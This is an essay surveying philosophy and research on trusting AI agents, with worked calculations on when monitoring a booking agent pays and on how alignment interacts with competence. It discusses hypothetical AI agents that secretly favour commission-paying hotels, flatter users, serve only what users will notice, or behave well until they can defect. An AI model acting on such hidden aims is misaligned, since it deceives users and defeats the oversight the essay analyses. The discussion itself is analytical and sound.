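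One argument for this view is that trust has a function among people that it lacks with machines. A good friend keeps your secret partly because you trusted him with it. Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* points out that expecting a car not to break down doesn't make a breakdown less likely, and that the YouTube algorithm won't give better recommendations to people who trust it. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* develops the idea using work by Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, who argue that trust helps people cope with depending on one another. Trust can do this only if the trusted party responds to being trusted. The paper concludes that because narrow AI cannot respond, people should direct their trust to those who can.

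The comparison with a car is less convincing for an agent that reads messages, because the manager can tell it that she depends on it. To respond to trust in Jones's sense, the agent would have to treat her dependence as one of its reasons for acting. If she writes that she is giving the opening talk at nine and is counting on the agent to get her there, it might well book an earlier flight. That would not be evidence that it responds to her trust, because the time of the talk explains the choice, just as a satnav suggests an earlier start when the driver enters an arrival time.

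### What patients could lose

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) reaches the same conclusion as Ryan and considers what it would mean for medicine. He begins with two examples of reliance. Stan is a burglar who has watched Jane leave home at nine and come back at seven every Monday for a month. He plans to break in next Monday and is relying on her to keep to her routine. Brendan has a painful chronic illness, and Dr Smith has looked after him for 15 years. When the pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she will be able to help. It seems odd to say that Stan trusts Jane, but natural to say that Brendan trusts Dr Smith.

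Hatherley, like Ryan, distinguishes trust from reliance by motives and obligations. He quotes Russell Hardin, who said he might come to rely heavily on a "fully programmed automaton" but would not trust it in the usual sense, even if it were programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them. If an AI system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people will look to blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley compares trusting AI to trusting the sun to rise.

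He goes further than Ryan in holding that AI systems have no motivation at all. Ryan allows that developers might give a system motivational states but denies that it would feel anything. Ryan's version suits a booking agent better, because such an agent can have dispositions without feelings.

Hatherley worries that AI will take over the part of the doctor's work that patients depend on most. If a system becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors ought to defer to it. Dr Smith would then pass on judgements she had not made, and Brendan would be relying on something he could not trust. This could harm patients in practice, because those who trust their doctor are more willing to seek care, disclose sensitive information and stick to a treatment.

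When Hatherley was writing, the evidence that AI could match doctors was thin. A review he cites searched 31,587 articles and found only 14 that tested doctors and deep learning systems on the same data. Today the weaker part of his argument is the step from doctors deferring to AI to patients losing trust in doctors. Dr Smith could accept a machine's advice about a dose and still be the person who notices that Brendan has stopped sleeping, and he could still trust her for that. The loss would be greater if he no longer saw a doctor at all. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, also objects that at least one philosophical account of trust fits medical AI, and that some accounts don't require any particular motives.

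### Reasons not to build AI that people can trust, or to ask people to trust it

In *Artificial Goodwill and Human Vulnerability*, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarises, Nicholas George Carroll argues that engineers might one day be able to build trustworthy AI but would do better not to. He starts from Annette Baier's idea that trust is reliance on goodwill, and finds three things that goodwill in a machine could be: an absence of ill will, which would only count if the machine were capable of ill will; friendly feelings; or a disposition to treat the fact that somebody is counting on it as a compelling reason to act.

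According to Carroll, today's systems have none of these. A future system might, but even a strong disposition sometimes fails to show in behavior, as when a kind person acts cruelly. If an artificial nanny looked after a child out of affection and that affection failed one morning, Carroll argues, it would have betrayed the family. A nanny that was merely reliable could also fail, but its failure would be no more a betrayal than a bookshelf's collapse. Since people can choose what they build, Carroll thinks they should avoid the added risk of betrayal.

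The parents' main worry is the child, even though betrayal hurts in a way that a breakdown doesn't. A nanny that malfunctions near a hot stove is as dangerous as one that stops caring. A bookshelf is a poor model for the job, since it only has to hold up books. A nanny has to decide whether a cough needs a doctor and whether a rule matters today, and nobody can write those decisions down beforehand. A nanny disposed to respond to the child's needs might make them better. If so, leaving out that disposition would spare the parents a betrayal but lead to more mistakes. Carroll's argument works best where goodwill wouldn't improve performance, as in software that unlocks a phone by recognising a face.

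In *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, the subject of another OwnYourAI *Enterprise AI Analysis*, Giacomo Zanotti argues that designers and regulators should try to make AI systems trustworthy rather than try to make people trust them. By trustworthiness he means qualities of the system, such as safety, fairness and transparency. Trust is a psychological state, and many of the things that influence it have little to do with those qualities. Some common ways of increasing trust, such as making a system seem human, are also ethically doubtful. And people who trust a system tend to stop monitoring it, which is dangerous when its risks are serious or largely unknown.

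Unlike Ryan, Zanotti thinks it can make sense to speak of trusting AI. *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) argues that the case against speaking this way rests on two unwarranted assumptions, one about how trustworthy AI relates to trust between people and the other about whether the word "trust" has to be meant literally. His advice therefore doesn't depend on settling what trust is. It concerns features like the friendly manner that developers gave the Team Agent, the workplace assistant that some colleagues treated as a teammate.

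Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, agree with Ryan that AI cannot be morally trustworthy, and they think it is unethical to promote trust in something that cannot deserve it. They also argue that moral trust is unnecessary, because a system that communicates how reliable it is gives people enough to know when to follow it in high-stakes decisions.

If people are to keep monitoring, as Zanotti wants, the manager needs some way to decide how much is enough.

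### Trust as reliance that needs less monitoring

Ferrario proposes to keep the word "trust" but use it for a property of reliance that comes in degrees, rather than for a special kind of relationship, as most philosophers do. On this view, people who rely on something always trust it to some degree. They trust a system more when they put fewer resources into monitoring it and when they expect to gain more from relying on it. The expected gain depends partly on how confident they are that the system will succeed.

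Ferrario and Loi (2022) describe an earlier form of this idea, "trust as anti-monitoring", in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. Someone who relies on a system with positive expectations and checks it very little has a high level of trust in it. Ferrario and Loi use this to examine the common claim that explanations make people trust AI. For the claim to be true, an explanation would have to justify the belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief would have to cause people to check less. They doubt that this happens for a doctor who uses the system. It may happen for the public, who rely on the doctor and the system together. Patients have reason to trust that pair only if they can trust the doctor to keep checking the system instead of trusting it completely.

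Ferrario's later paper adds that reliance should be *appropriate*, meaning that people follow the system where it is right and their own judgement where it is wrong. His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to look for signs of COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues are equally good at knowing when to follow the system, but Bob puts in far more effort. He reads the technical documentation, interrupts colleagues on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and has had an engineer build him a special interface for inspecting the system. On Ferrario's account, Bob's colleagues therefore trust the system more than he does.

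People can rely on a system appropriately by luck, so Ferrario also asks that their reliance be *calibrated*, meaning that they rely on the system because they have correctly judged what it can do. On this account, a system is trustworthy if its capabilities give people good reasons to rely on it with little monitoring. Bob's long hours with the interface count as low trust at the time, but what he learns may justify checking less later. His trust can also rise if his hospital requires the same checks every time, because he may grow more confident in the results.

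This account is useful to researchers because time spent checking is much easier to measure than goodwill. For example, they could add an explanation tool to Bob's system and see whether he needs to check it less often after several months. Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework systematically and that it doesn't yet explain how people develop their confidence in a system.

Trust and monitoring are less closely linked than Ferrario's account suggests. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that Mayer and colleagues deliberately separate the two, although their theory can accommodate the intuition behind Ferrario's. A manager who is too busy to check an agent may not trust it at all. Ferrario's account also implies that Stan, Hatherley's burglar, trusts Jane a great deal if he stops watching the house because he is sure of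 her habits. Ferrario could accept this, since he doubts that intuitions about human relationships should decide how we talk about machines, but his "trust" would then be very different from what Ryan says AI cannot have. Ryan and Ferrario still agree on much, including that people can rely on AI and should base that reliance on what it can actually do.

### When a check is worth making

Ferrario's approach suggests a calculation that the manager could really do. Suppose the agent also files her team's expense claims. It takes her 2 minutes to check a claim, her check catches 80% of errors, and an error she misses costs her 60 minutes to sort out later. If a proportion *p* of claims contain an error, and fixing one that she catches takes no time, then checking a claim saves her on average

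0.8 × 60 × *p* = 48*p* minutes

and costs her 2. Checking pays when 48*p* is greater than 2, which is when *p* is above about 4.2%. If the agent gets 10% of claims wrong, each check saves nearly 5 minutes. If it gets 1% wrong, she spends 2 minutes to save about 29 seconds, and would do better to leave it alone.

To use this rule, she has to know the error rate, which she can learn only by checking. If she knew for certain that 71 claims in a row were correct, and errors were independent, she could put a 95% upper bound of just under 4.2% on the rate. Because her checks miss one error in five, she would need to check 89 claims and find no errors to get the same bound. She would have to check for nearly three hours before she could stop, and she could infer little from the bound about claims unlike those 89.

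The threshold also moves a great deal with the job.

| Job | Time per check | Errors the check catches | Cost of a missed error | Checking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claims | 2 minutes | 80% | 60 minutes | 4.2% |
| Names on international tickets | 2 minutes | 80% | 600 minutes | 0.42% |
| Choice of hotel | 2 minutes | 10% | 60 minutes | 33% |

The last row is difficult because the manager's check catches so little. In 2 minutes she can see that the hotel exists and is within budget, but she will rarely notice that a better one was available across the road. The check therefore isn't worth making even if the agent chooses badly 30% of the time. If she sensibly stops checking, the drop in monitoring looks like a rise in trust, although the agent hasn't earned any. Ferrario would rightly answer that her reliance is not appropriate, because she is following the agent when it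 is wrong, but she can't discover this from her own checks. She would have to spend much longer looking, perhaps by planning a few trips herself and comparing the results.

Another approach is to reduce monitoring in stages as the system builds a track record. Suppose a health service let an AI system prescribe acne medication without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterward for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

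If physicians who would notice any error found none in the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%. After 500 without an error, it would be about 0.6%. Whether those figures are low enough depends on how much harm a wrong prescription does. Replacing advance approval with later review would also mean that physicians could correct a bad prescription but not prevent it. A weekly sample would miss most isolated mistakes, but it could reveal that the system had started to get worse, for instance after an update.

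By the final stage, most patients would be using a treatment that no doctor chose or approved for them, which is the situation Hatherley worried about. The health service could limit the danger by giving the system very little discretion, for instance by letting it choose only from a short list of creams. A physician reviewing a case could then consider every option the system had, so the review should catch a much larger share of errors than the manager's glance at a hotel booking.

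### Relying on an agent that has discretion

When we rely on something, we rely on it to do something in particular. A good record might give the manager excellent reason to rely on the agent to get seven people to the conference and back for under $12,000. But hundreds of different trips fit that description, and she has left the choice among them to the agent. Ryan's view allows her to rely on the agent to choose well, but she still needs a reason to think it will, and past trips are a weak guide to choices unlike the ones it has already made.

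Suppose two agents have each booked 50 trips that pleased the manager. One looks for hotels that suit the team. The other looks for hotels that pay its developer the highest commission. In every city so far these have been the same hotels, so the agents' records are identical. In the next city, the hotel with the best commission is an hour from the venue. The manager has a strong reason to prefer the first agent, though neither needs to have feelings and it would make no sense to blame either. Her reason is about reliance, because she wants to know which agent will book a hotel near the venue.

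The same is true of the people in the philosophers' own examples. Stan's month of Mondays gives him some idea of what Jane will do, but if she goes out to work, she will be at home on a public holiday. To predict that, he needs to know why she goes out, even though he has no interest in her goodwill. The women in Potter's example can rely on their employer as long as he fears the law. If the law changed, or he thought that nobody would find out, they would need to know what he wanted. In a passage that Ferrario quotes, Richard Holton observes that we can rely on a person to stay somewhere by planning on the supposition that they are motivated to stay, and not only on the supposition that they have no choice.

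Defenders of the view can accept this and count an agent's aims among the capabilities that make it reliable. Ferrario's idea of trustworthiness already covers safety and fairness as well as accuracy, and Ryan allows for motivational states without feelings, which leaves room for aims. The defenders could still be right that the agent cannot feel goodwill or take the blame. But reliance would be less simple than it appeared, because finding out what a system will pursue in new circumstances is much harder than counting its mistakes.

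They could also recommend giving the agent fewer choices, as the short list does for the prescribing system. The manager might restrict it to hotels within a ten-minute walk of the venue, or have it send her three itineraries to choose from. Each rule makes the agent more like a tool and its record more informative. But she has to think of the rules herself, and each time she chooses an itinerary she takes back some of the work. Restrictions may be worthwhile for prescribing acne cream, if a short list covers most of what patients need, but they are less worthwhile for a year of a team's travel, because she won't foresee many of the choices that matter.

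## The view that trust needs the system's aims to match the user's

Some researchers conclude that people who leave such choices to an AI system have to trust its aims as well as its abilities. The manager then needs good reason to believe that her agent can book a trip, and that it will aim for roughly what she would have when her instructions don't cover a choice.

### Competence and alignment

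Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of this view in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* They work at Google, which makes such assistants. They argue that an assistant deserves trust if it is both competent and aligned with the user's values and interests, and that a user's trust is justified if the evidence gives her good reason to believe both. They apply the same two conditions to the company that develops the assistant, since it has its own interests.

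A user can be right that an AI system is competent but wrong that its aims match their own. In one example, someone thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit them, but its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. The flights leave on time and the rooms are clean, so the user may never find out.

Alignment in this sense includes both benevolence and integrity, two of the qualities that Mayer and colleagues identified as grounds for trusting people. An agent could have one without the other. It might benefit the team by falsely telling a hotel that they work for a charity to get a cheaper room. Or it might strictly follow the company's policy of taking the lowest fare and put everyone on a dawn flight.

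*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the quality of an agent's work from whether the agent stays within what the user has authorised. If an agent sends an email, the user has to judge both whether the email is good and whether the agent should have sent it.

Failures of competence and failures of alignment can be hard to tell apart. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant that gives convincing but unsafe advice after being trained on an online forum where non-experts discuss their health. They count this as misalignment, but the problem could also be a lack of medical knowledge. We can distinguish the two by asking whether a more capable version would give safer advice. If it would, the problem was competence. But if the assistant has learned to write whatever forum users find convincing, greater capability would make its bad advice more persuasive.

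A system's warm manner is poor evidence that it shares the user's aims, just as it is poor evidence of competence, because an agent seeking a commission can easily write friendly messages. Yet according to Manzini and colleagues, a human-like assistant can seem to share the user's interests, and people form emotional bonds with such systems even when they know they are talking to a machine.

### Why uncertainty might make room for trust

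Ryan and Hatherley would object that an assistant has no motives, so people can rely on it but not trust it. Manzini and colleagues agree that AI systems lack the psychological states and commitments of a full moral agent, and therefore cannot truly betray anyone. But they think trust still applies, because users face a kind of uncertainty that reliance does not cover.

On this view, reliability is a law-like regularity that people can predict from past performance without considering anyone's values. People need trust when they can't make such predictions, and they need less of it as they gain evidence. Between people, the uncertainty is about whether the other person's motives and commitments will hold. With an AI system, it comes from the system's complexity and opacity, its freedom to choose its own actions, and the complicated world in which it acts. In both cases, the person who trusts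 is vulnerable.

Uncertainty alone can't make something a matter of trust. A gambler doesn't know where a roulette ball will land, but he isn't trusting the wheel when he bets. The argument is more convincing if we limit it to uncertainty about what a system will pursue. The manager may not know whether a storm will delay the flight, but that isn't a question of trust between her and her agent. It is much closer to one if she wonders whether the agent will pass over a good hotel because it pays no commission, as she might with a human travel agent.

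Manzini and colleagues also note that many people experience their relationship with an AI system as one of trust, even when they know it has no intentions. Theorists who dismiss this experience as a mistake could overlook how vulnerable those people are to anyone who misuses the technology. This is a good reason to study the experience, but it doesn't show that the trust is well founded.

### When more competence makes things worse

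Competence is valuable only if the agent is trying to do the right thing. Suppose the manager measures the value of delegating a job in hours of her time. She gains 10 hours if the agent succeeds, and loses 5 if it has the right aim but fails, as when a booking falls through. She loses 200 if it competently pursues the wrong aim, for instance by treating saving money as its only goal and committing the company to a year of non-refundable rooms on the edge of town.

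Let *c* be the chance that the agent achieves whatever it is trying to achieve, and *a* the chance that it is trying to achieve what she wants. Assume that the two are independent, and that an agent with the wrong aim costs only 5 hours if it fails. The expected value of delegating is then

*a*[10*c* − 5(1 − *c*)] + (1 − *a*)[−200*c* − 5(1 − *c*)] = *c*(210*a* − 195) − 5

If competence is 90% likely and alignment is 99% likely, delegating is worth about 6.6 hours. If alignment is only 95% likely, delegating is worth about −1 hour, so she would do better to book the trip herself.

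Competence appears in the formula only as a multiplier of 210*a* − 195, which is zero when *a* is 195/210, or about 93%. A more competent agent is better for the manager only when *a* is higher than that. When *a* is lower, more competence makes delegation worse, because the expected gain from an aligned agent is smaller than the expected harm from a misaligned agent that has become better at pursuing its own aims.

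| Chance that the agent is aligned | Value at 50% competence | Value at 90% competence | Value at 99% competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.5 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| 95% | −2.8 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 90% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −10.9 |

If an agent is 95% likely to be aligned, the value of using it rises with its competence but never gets above zero. Even a perfectly competent agent would have to be more than 95.2% likely to be aligned before it was worth using. The developer would therefore need to improve the agent's alignment rather than its skill.

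The manager can also reduce the damage a misaligned agent could do. If a success is worth *S*, a failure loses *F* and pursuing the wrong aim loses *M*, the threshold is (*M* − *F*)/(*S* + *M*). If she caps the agent's spending and requires her approval for any contract, so that the worst outcome loses 20 hours instead of 200, the threshold falls from 93% to 50%. An agent with 90% competence is then worth using if it is more than about 69% likely to be aligned.

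The example treats alignment as all or nothing, but people often delegate to others whose aims only partly match their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of financial advisers, who charge fees their clients would rather not pay, and doctors, who spend less time on each case than the patient would like. People use them anyway because their skill more than makes up for the mismatch.

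Herrmann and colleagues show that how much alignment a person needs depends on how much she delegates. They consider someone willing to delegate any decision to an ideally rational agent that knows its own beliefs and values, and prove that if she learned those beliefs and values, the agent would have to share every preference she then had between two options. If it ranked any pair the other way round, she might face a choice between those two, and the agent would choose the one she liked less.

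Delegating one kind of decision requires much less agreement. An example is betting on rain with tickets that pay $1 if it rains. A woman thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and her agent will put it at either 60% or 40%. She believes the agent is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain when the agent says 60% and certainly stay dry when it says 40%.

If a ticket costs 50 cents, the agent buys one only when it is going to rain, which is better than the user could do alone. If a ticket costs 90 cents, the agent never buys. She would disagree with that if she heard its forecast of 60%, but she wouldn't have bought a ticket without the agent either, so she has lost nothing. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by delegating. The agent in this example shares her values and differs only in its beliefs, but Herrmann and colleagues argue that delegating a limited range of decisions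 can also make sense when values differ considerably.

Their framework includes a factor called *reach*, the range of actions open to an agent. An agent that can conduct high-stakes negotiations will face decisions the manager would never have faced herself. Some of these will be opportunities, but in others a small difference in values could lead to large losses. The requirement that aims match is therefore best understood as a matter of degree. An agent that can only compare train times needs to share very few of the manager's priorities, while one with her email account and a company card needs to share many more.

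### Goodwill, commitments and self-interest

Philosophers disagree about which motive makes a person trustworthy, and their answers suggest different things to look for in an AI system.

For Baier, the motive is goodwill. An agent with goodwill would have to give weight to the manager's interests even where she had not mentioned them. If it saw in her calendar that a colleague was recovering from an operation, it would look for a direct flight. Hatherley denies that AI systems have any goodwill towards us, but whether they do depends partly on how broadly we define the word. The philosopher Karen Jones once defended a goodwill account but gave it up because of this problem of definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she came to think that defining goodwill narrowly, as friendly feeling, doesn't work, while a broad definition covers any positive motive, even one that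 isn't directed at the person who trusts. An AI system probably has no friendly feeling, but it could too easily count as having goodwill in the broad sense.

Richard Holton shows that relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust, using the example of a confidence trickster who counts on a kind person's goodwill to get their money without trusting them. Zac Cogley responds that trust also involves believing that the other person *owes* you goodwill, which the trickster doesn't believe.

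A trickster could treat an AI agent the same way. He might write to the booking agent, pretending to be a stranded colleague, and ask for the team's passport numbers. An agent that was kind to everybody would be easy to fool. The manager needs one that can tell whom it owes help, and Cogley's version of goodwill comes closer to this than simple kindness does.

Katherine Hawley argues that trust instead requires a commitment, whatever the motive for keeping it. In one of her examples, a man relies on his partner to make dinner every night. She has never committed to this, so he is not trusting her to do it and has no reason to feel betrayed if she stops.

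Hawley's account might apply to AI, since an agent wouldn't need feelings to do what it had committed itself to, but it is unclear whether an AI agent can have commitments at all. Producing the sentence "I will stay within budget" doesn't show that it has one, since a recorded message can produce the same sentence. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, doubt that a tool can have the kind of commitments or obligations that would make it trustworthy.

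Nejati-Mehr and colleagues compare two approaches to building safe AI. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude discusses Claude much as if it were a person, which is at least consistent with treating it as something people could trust. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to have no agency at all. Both approaches rely on honesty, but Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think honesty makes sense only for the first. If a system is safe because it is only a tool, its designers should ask whether it is reliable, as they would of a calculator.

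*Commitment* has another meaning in research on how agents interact. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a commitment is credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. An AI system could be credibly committed to erasing private information after using it, whereas a person can't forget at will. If the agent is incapable of keeping the information, the manager is relying on a mechanism, much as she relies on a lock, and no longer needs to trust the agent to keep its word. But a commitment that nobody can undo may also stop people from correcting a serious mistake, and a system could use one to make a threat more convincing.

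Keeping a commitment may not be what the other person wanted. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The rescuers were committed to saving officers first, but the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their commitment, and felt betrayed when they kept it. Similarly, the manager would not want an agent to stick to its $12,000 limit if a storm left seven people stranded overnight in an airport.

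In the passage InterPARES Trust quotes, Russell Hardin calls the motive in his account *encapsulated interest* because someone who wants the relationship to continue makes your interests part of their own. To have this motive, an AI system would need something like a stake in being used again. A spreadsheet has no such stake, but a developer could reward an agent during training whenever customers renewed their subscriptions, and the agent might come to pursue renewals.

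The Stanford Encyclopedia's objection to Hardin describes a sexist employer who, unlike Potter's, treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He looks after the interests that would make them leave if he neglected them, but ignores their interest in not being objectified, because they don't know about his daydreams. An agent that pursued renewals would have a similar reason to look after only what the manager notices. She will notice if the team arrives late, but probably won't notice if a better hotel was available across the road.

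Such an agent might also agree with her too readily. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sycophancy can encourage agreement at the expense of useful correction. Encapsulated interest therefore protects her least in the choices she is worst at monitoring. Commitments help with requirements that are explicit or that come with a familiar role. For the rest, she needs an agent that gives weight to her interests whether or not she will find out, which is closer to goodwill.

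### Norms that protect other people

An agent can serve its user well and still harm other people. Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, mentions the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a care robot tries to keep Frank, an old man, active and healthy by helping him return to jewel theft. Frank may have good reason to trust the robot, but the people it helps him rob do not.

Kuipers, a computer scientist, argues that societies depend on cooperation and that cooperation depends on trust. He illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners must each decide, without talking, whether to testify against the other. Each serves one year if both stay silent and three if both testify. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves four. Whatever his partner does, a prisoner serves one year less by testifying. Two self-interested prisoners will therefore both testify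 and serve three years, although they could have served one. To do better, each would have to trust the other to stay silent.

AI textbooks commonly define a rational agent as one that maximises its expected utility, where utility is a number that represents how much the agent prefers each outcome. This number could in principle include other people's welfare, but Kuipers says it usually represents only the agent's own reward. Such an agent will exploit anyone who makes themselves vulnerable to it. People then stop taking that risk, and everyone loses the benefits of cooperation.

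Societies prevent much of this with norms, such as keeping promises, not stealing and driving on the correct side of the road. When nearly all drivers follow the rule, they can travel faster and more safely without negotiating with each driver they meet. Kuipers concludes that robots will have to follow social norms to earn people's trust. They don't have to be true moral agents who can take responsibility for what they do.

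Even if each system's aims match its user's, the systems' combined effects can harm all the users. Suppose every booking agent reserves rooms at five hotels and cancels four on the last day that cancellation is free. Each agent is serving its own user loyally, but hotels would soon stop offering free cancellation, and all the users would be worse off. Manzini and colleagues' definition of alignment doesn't rule this out, because they understand integrity as following principles that the *truster* accepts, and a manager who uses such an agent might be happy with five reservations.

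However, norms leave many choices open, such as how the agent should weigh a colleague's sleep against $400. Kuipers acknowledges that rules have exceptions and unintended consequences, and proposes that robots also learn from particular cases. A good driver slows down when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may be running after it, and a self-driving car could learn to do the same. Kuipers adds that if many cars shared the same ethical knowledge, the behaviour of one would be evidence about all the others. That would help people decide whether to trust them, but a mistake in what one car had learned could also appear in every car at once.

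### Disagreements with a tool and with a teammate

An agent that chooses some of the steps itself will sometimes make a choice the user thinks is wrong. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that how people handle such a disagreement depends on their *mental model* of the system, the simplified picture they use to understand and predict it.

They distinguish *performance-based* from *relation-based* trust, much as Everett and colleagues separate trust in a system's performance from trust in its sincerity and ethics. People who see an AI system as an advanced tool need only performance-based trust, while those who see it as a human-like teammate need that and also care about its intentions.

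According to Matthews and colleagues, a disagreement with a tool is a technical matter. Suppose a program and an employee reach different conclusions about whether an email is a scam. Both use the same warning signs, such as spelling mistakes and a false sender address, but weight them differently. The weights can be compared, checked against the evidence and adjusted to a compromise. If the employee gives spelling mistakes half of the total weight and the program gives them a fifth, the compromise could be 35%.

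A disagreement with a teammate is more likely to involve competing stories about what is going on. Matthews and colleagues compare this with a parole board imagining a prisoner's life after release. He might live with a supportive family and find work, or he might go back to the drug dealers he met in prison, and it makes no sense to average the two stories.

Similarly, if the booking agent proposes skipping the opening dinner so the team can rest, but the manager thinks the dinner is the main reason for going, they disagree about what the trip is for. She would want to talk it through, which would help only if she believed the agent was arguing in good faith. Matthews and colleagues therefore expect data to resolve disagreements with tools and dialogue to resolve those with teammates.

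Their own experiment shows that dialogue can also reduce trust. Participants in a simulation judged whether urban scenes contained a threat, and a robot partner disagreed with them most of the time. Some could have a scripted conversation in which the robot justified its view, and in one version they also heard its "inner speech", a spoken account of its reasoning. Others received only a single explanation or a statement that the robot meant well. The researchers expected conversation and inner speech to increase trust and willingness to compromise, but both reduced them.

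Matthews and colleagues suggest that the talking robot came across as an obstructive teammate, and that participants in the other groups treated the robot as a tool that could make mistakes. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results and describe their theory as preliminary. Inner speech has had positive effects in other studies, where people cooperated with a physical robot with little conflict.

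The theory also makes the tool case look easier than it is. Whether an email is a scam is a matter of fact, so evidence can show which warning signs deserve more weight. But suppose the manager gives equal weight to cost and travel time, while the agent gives cost 80% of the weight. No data can show which weighting is right, because the weights express priorities. Even if she thinks of the agent as only a tool, its aims could still differ from hers.

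### Motives without feelings

The obvious objection is that talk of motives is anthropomorphic. Developers produce an agent by adjusting numbers, and its warm messages make it easy to mistake the agent for a person.

Defenders can reply that by a motive they mean only a stable disposition to pursue some ends over others. If the nearest hotel is full, the agent looks for the next nearest. If that hotel's website is down, it sends an email. Its methods change, but it keeps looking for somewhere close to the venue. Someone who knows this can predict what it will do in a city where it has never made a booking, whether or not it has feelings. A thermostat also keeps returning a room to the same temperature, but it has only one way of doing so, and mentioning motives would add nothing to a description of how it works.

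This reply is enough for the delegation example, where all that matters is what the agent will pursue. But it gives up much of what philosophers mean by trust. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues hold that to trust someone is to treat them as a person, so that it is fitting to feel grateful if they do what they were trusted to do and betrayed if they don't. A disposition neither justifies these responses nor creates an obligation. The manager may be able to predict that the agent will stay within budget, but she has no claim on it to do so, whereas she would have one on an assistant who had promised. Ryan could reasonably say that she is still only *relying* on the agent, though with better information.

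The reply also depends on the system having stable dispositions. Herrmann and colleagues note that neural networks' preferences may be inconsistent or change with context. If an agent puts comfort first when the manager writes a long message and price first when she writes a short one, it has no settled priority for her to compare with her own.

Even a stable disposition can be hard to identify from good behaviour. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine a woman called Malevolent Melanie, who plans to steal all of her victim's money. To gain his trust, she helps him whenever he needs it and cooperates in conversation. Each action alone gives him a reason to trust her, but as part of her plan it is a reason to distrust her.

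She is disposed to help him until she can get at the money, and until then she behaves just as a real friend would. The disposition that matters therefore includes what she would do in a situation that has not yet come up. The same is true of an AI agent, so the manager cannot establish that its aims match her own just by counting the times it has been helpful.

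## The view that trust belongs with the people and institutions behind the system

If the manager cannot work out her agent's aims from its behaviour, she can look at the people who made it. They chose how to train it, decided when they had tested it enough and set the terms of sale. On one view, trust in an AI system derives from trust in the people who build, sell, test and regulate it, so someone who says she trusts her booking agent is really trusting them. In a similar example from Koskinen, people who cross a bridge are trusting its engineers. Engineers and companies can make promises and take the blame for breaking them, so Ryan's and Hatherley's objections to trusting software don't apply to trusting them.

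On this view, the manager would ask different questions, such as whether the developer takes commissions from hotels, who pays if the agent books the wrong week, and whether anyone outside the company has checked its claims.

Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, defend a milder version of this view. They note a tension in the European Union's AI Act, where the term "trustworthy AI" remains in use even though lawyers do not think an instrument can possess trust. They therefore extend the word "trustworthy" to artefacts by analogy. They argue that trustworthiness belongs to a network of relations that includes the AI system and in which people still play a fundamental role.

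It seems to follow that the same agent could be trustworthy in an office where somebody reads the booking confirmations and the developer answers complaints within a day, and untrustworthy in an office where neither happens. But if the first office switched to an agent that looked for commissions, its network would become less trustworthy even though the people were the same. So anyone assessing the network would still have to find out what the agent pursues.

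### Trusting motives and having confidence in rules

People often depend on strangers without knowing their motives. A hospital patient has never met most of the staff, but she believes professional norms, certificates and laws will lead them to look after her. Manzini and colleagues follow philosophers who call this *confidence*. These philosophers define trust as depending on beliefs about someone's motives, values or commitments, while confidence depends on beliefs about the outside rules that bind them. Where the other party may have competing interests, they recommend guarantees that reduce the need for trust. A company that sells AI agents is such a party, because it wants to please its customers and also to make money from them.

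In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier draws a similar line between *interpersonal* trust, which concerns a person's intentions, and *social* trust, which concerns reliability and predictability. He lists four things that lead people to behave well: morals, reputation, laws and security technologies. Morals and reputation work best among people who know one another, while laws and technologies also work among strangers and so can support much larger systems. You can ask a friend to take a parcel across town, but a worldwide delivery service needs contracts and tracking numbers. Driving a taxi was once among the most dangerous jobs in the United States, and Schneier credits Uber's surveillance and star ratings with making drivers and passengers safer from each other.

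Schneier worries that people confuse the two kinds of trust. Companies encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts, because they profit when customers think of them as friends. He expects AI assistants to make the mistake much more common, because an assistant talks like a person and needs a lot of information about its user to be useful. He uses the term "double agent" for an assistant that secretly works for its developer as well as its user. Search engines already put paid results at the top of the page, but paid influence is harder to notice in a friendly conversation than in a list of links.

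He doubts that the market will fix this, and he thinks governments are wrong to regulate AI systems instead of the companies that control them. His proposals include laws on transparency and safety, with penalties large enough to change how companies behave. He would also give developers a *fiduciary* duty, the legal obligation that doctors and lawyers have to act in their clients' best interests. He also wants universities, non-profit groups or governments to build public models and be politically accountable for them.

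A fiduciary duty would deal well with the commission-seeking agent, because a court could read the contracts if the developer took money from hotels while claiming to act for the manager. The duty would help less with a preference the agent picked up in training that nobody at the company intended or noticed. Schneier says AI systems have no agency and a human is always responsible for what they do, although he allows that this may not be true forever. But a company can be responsible for an agent's choices without being able to predict them.

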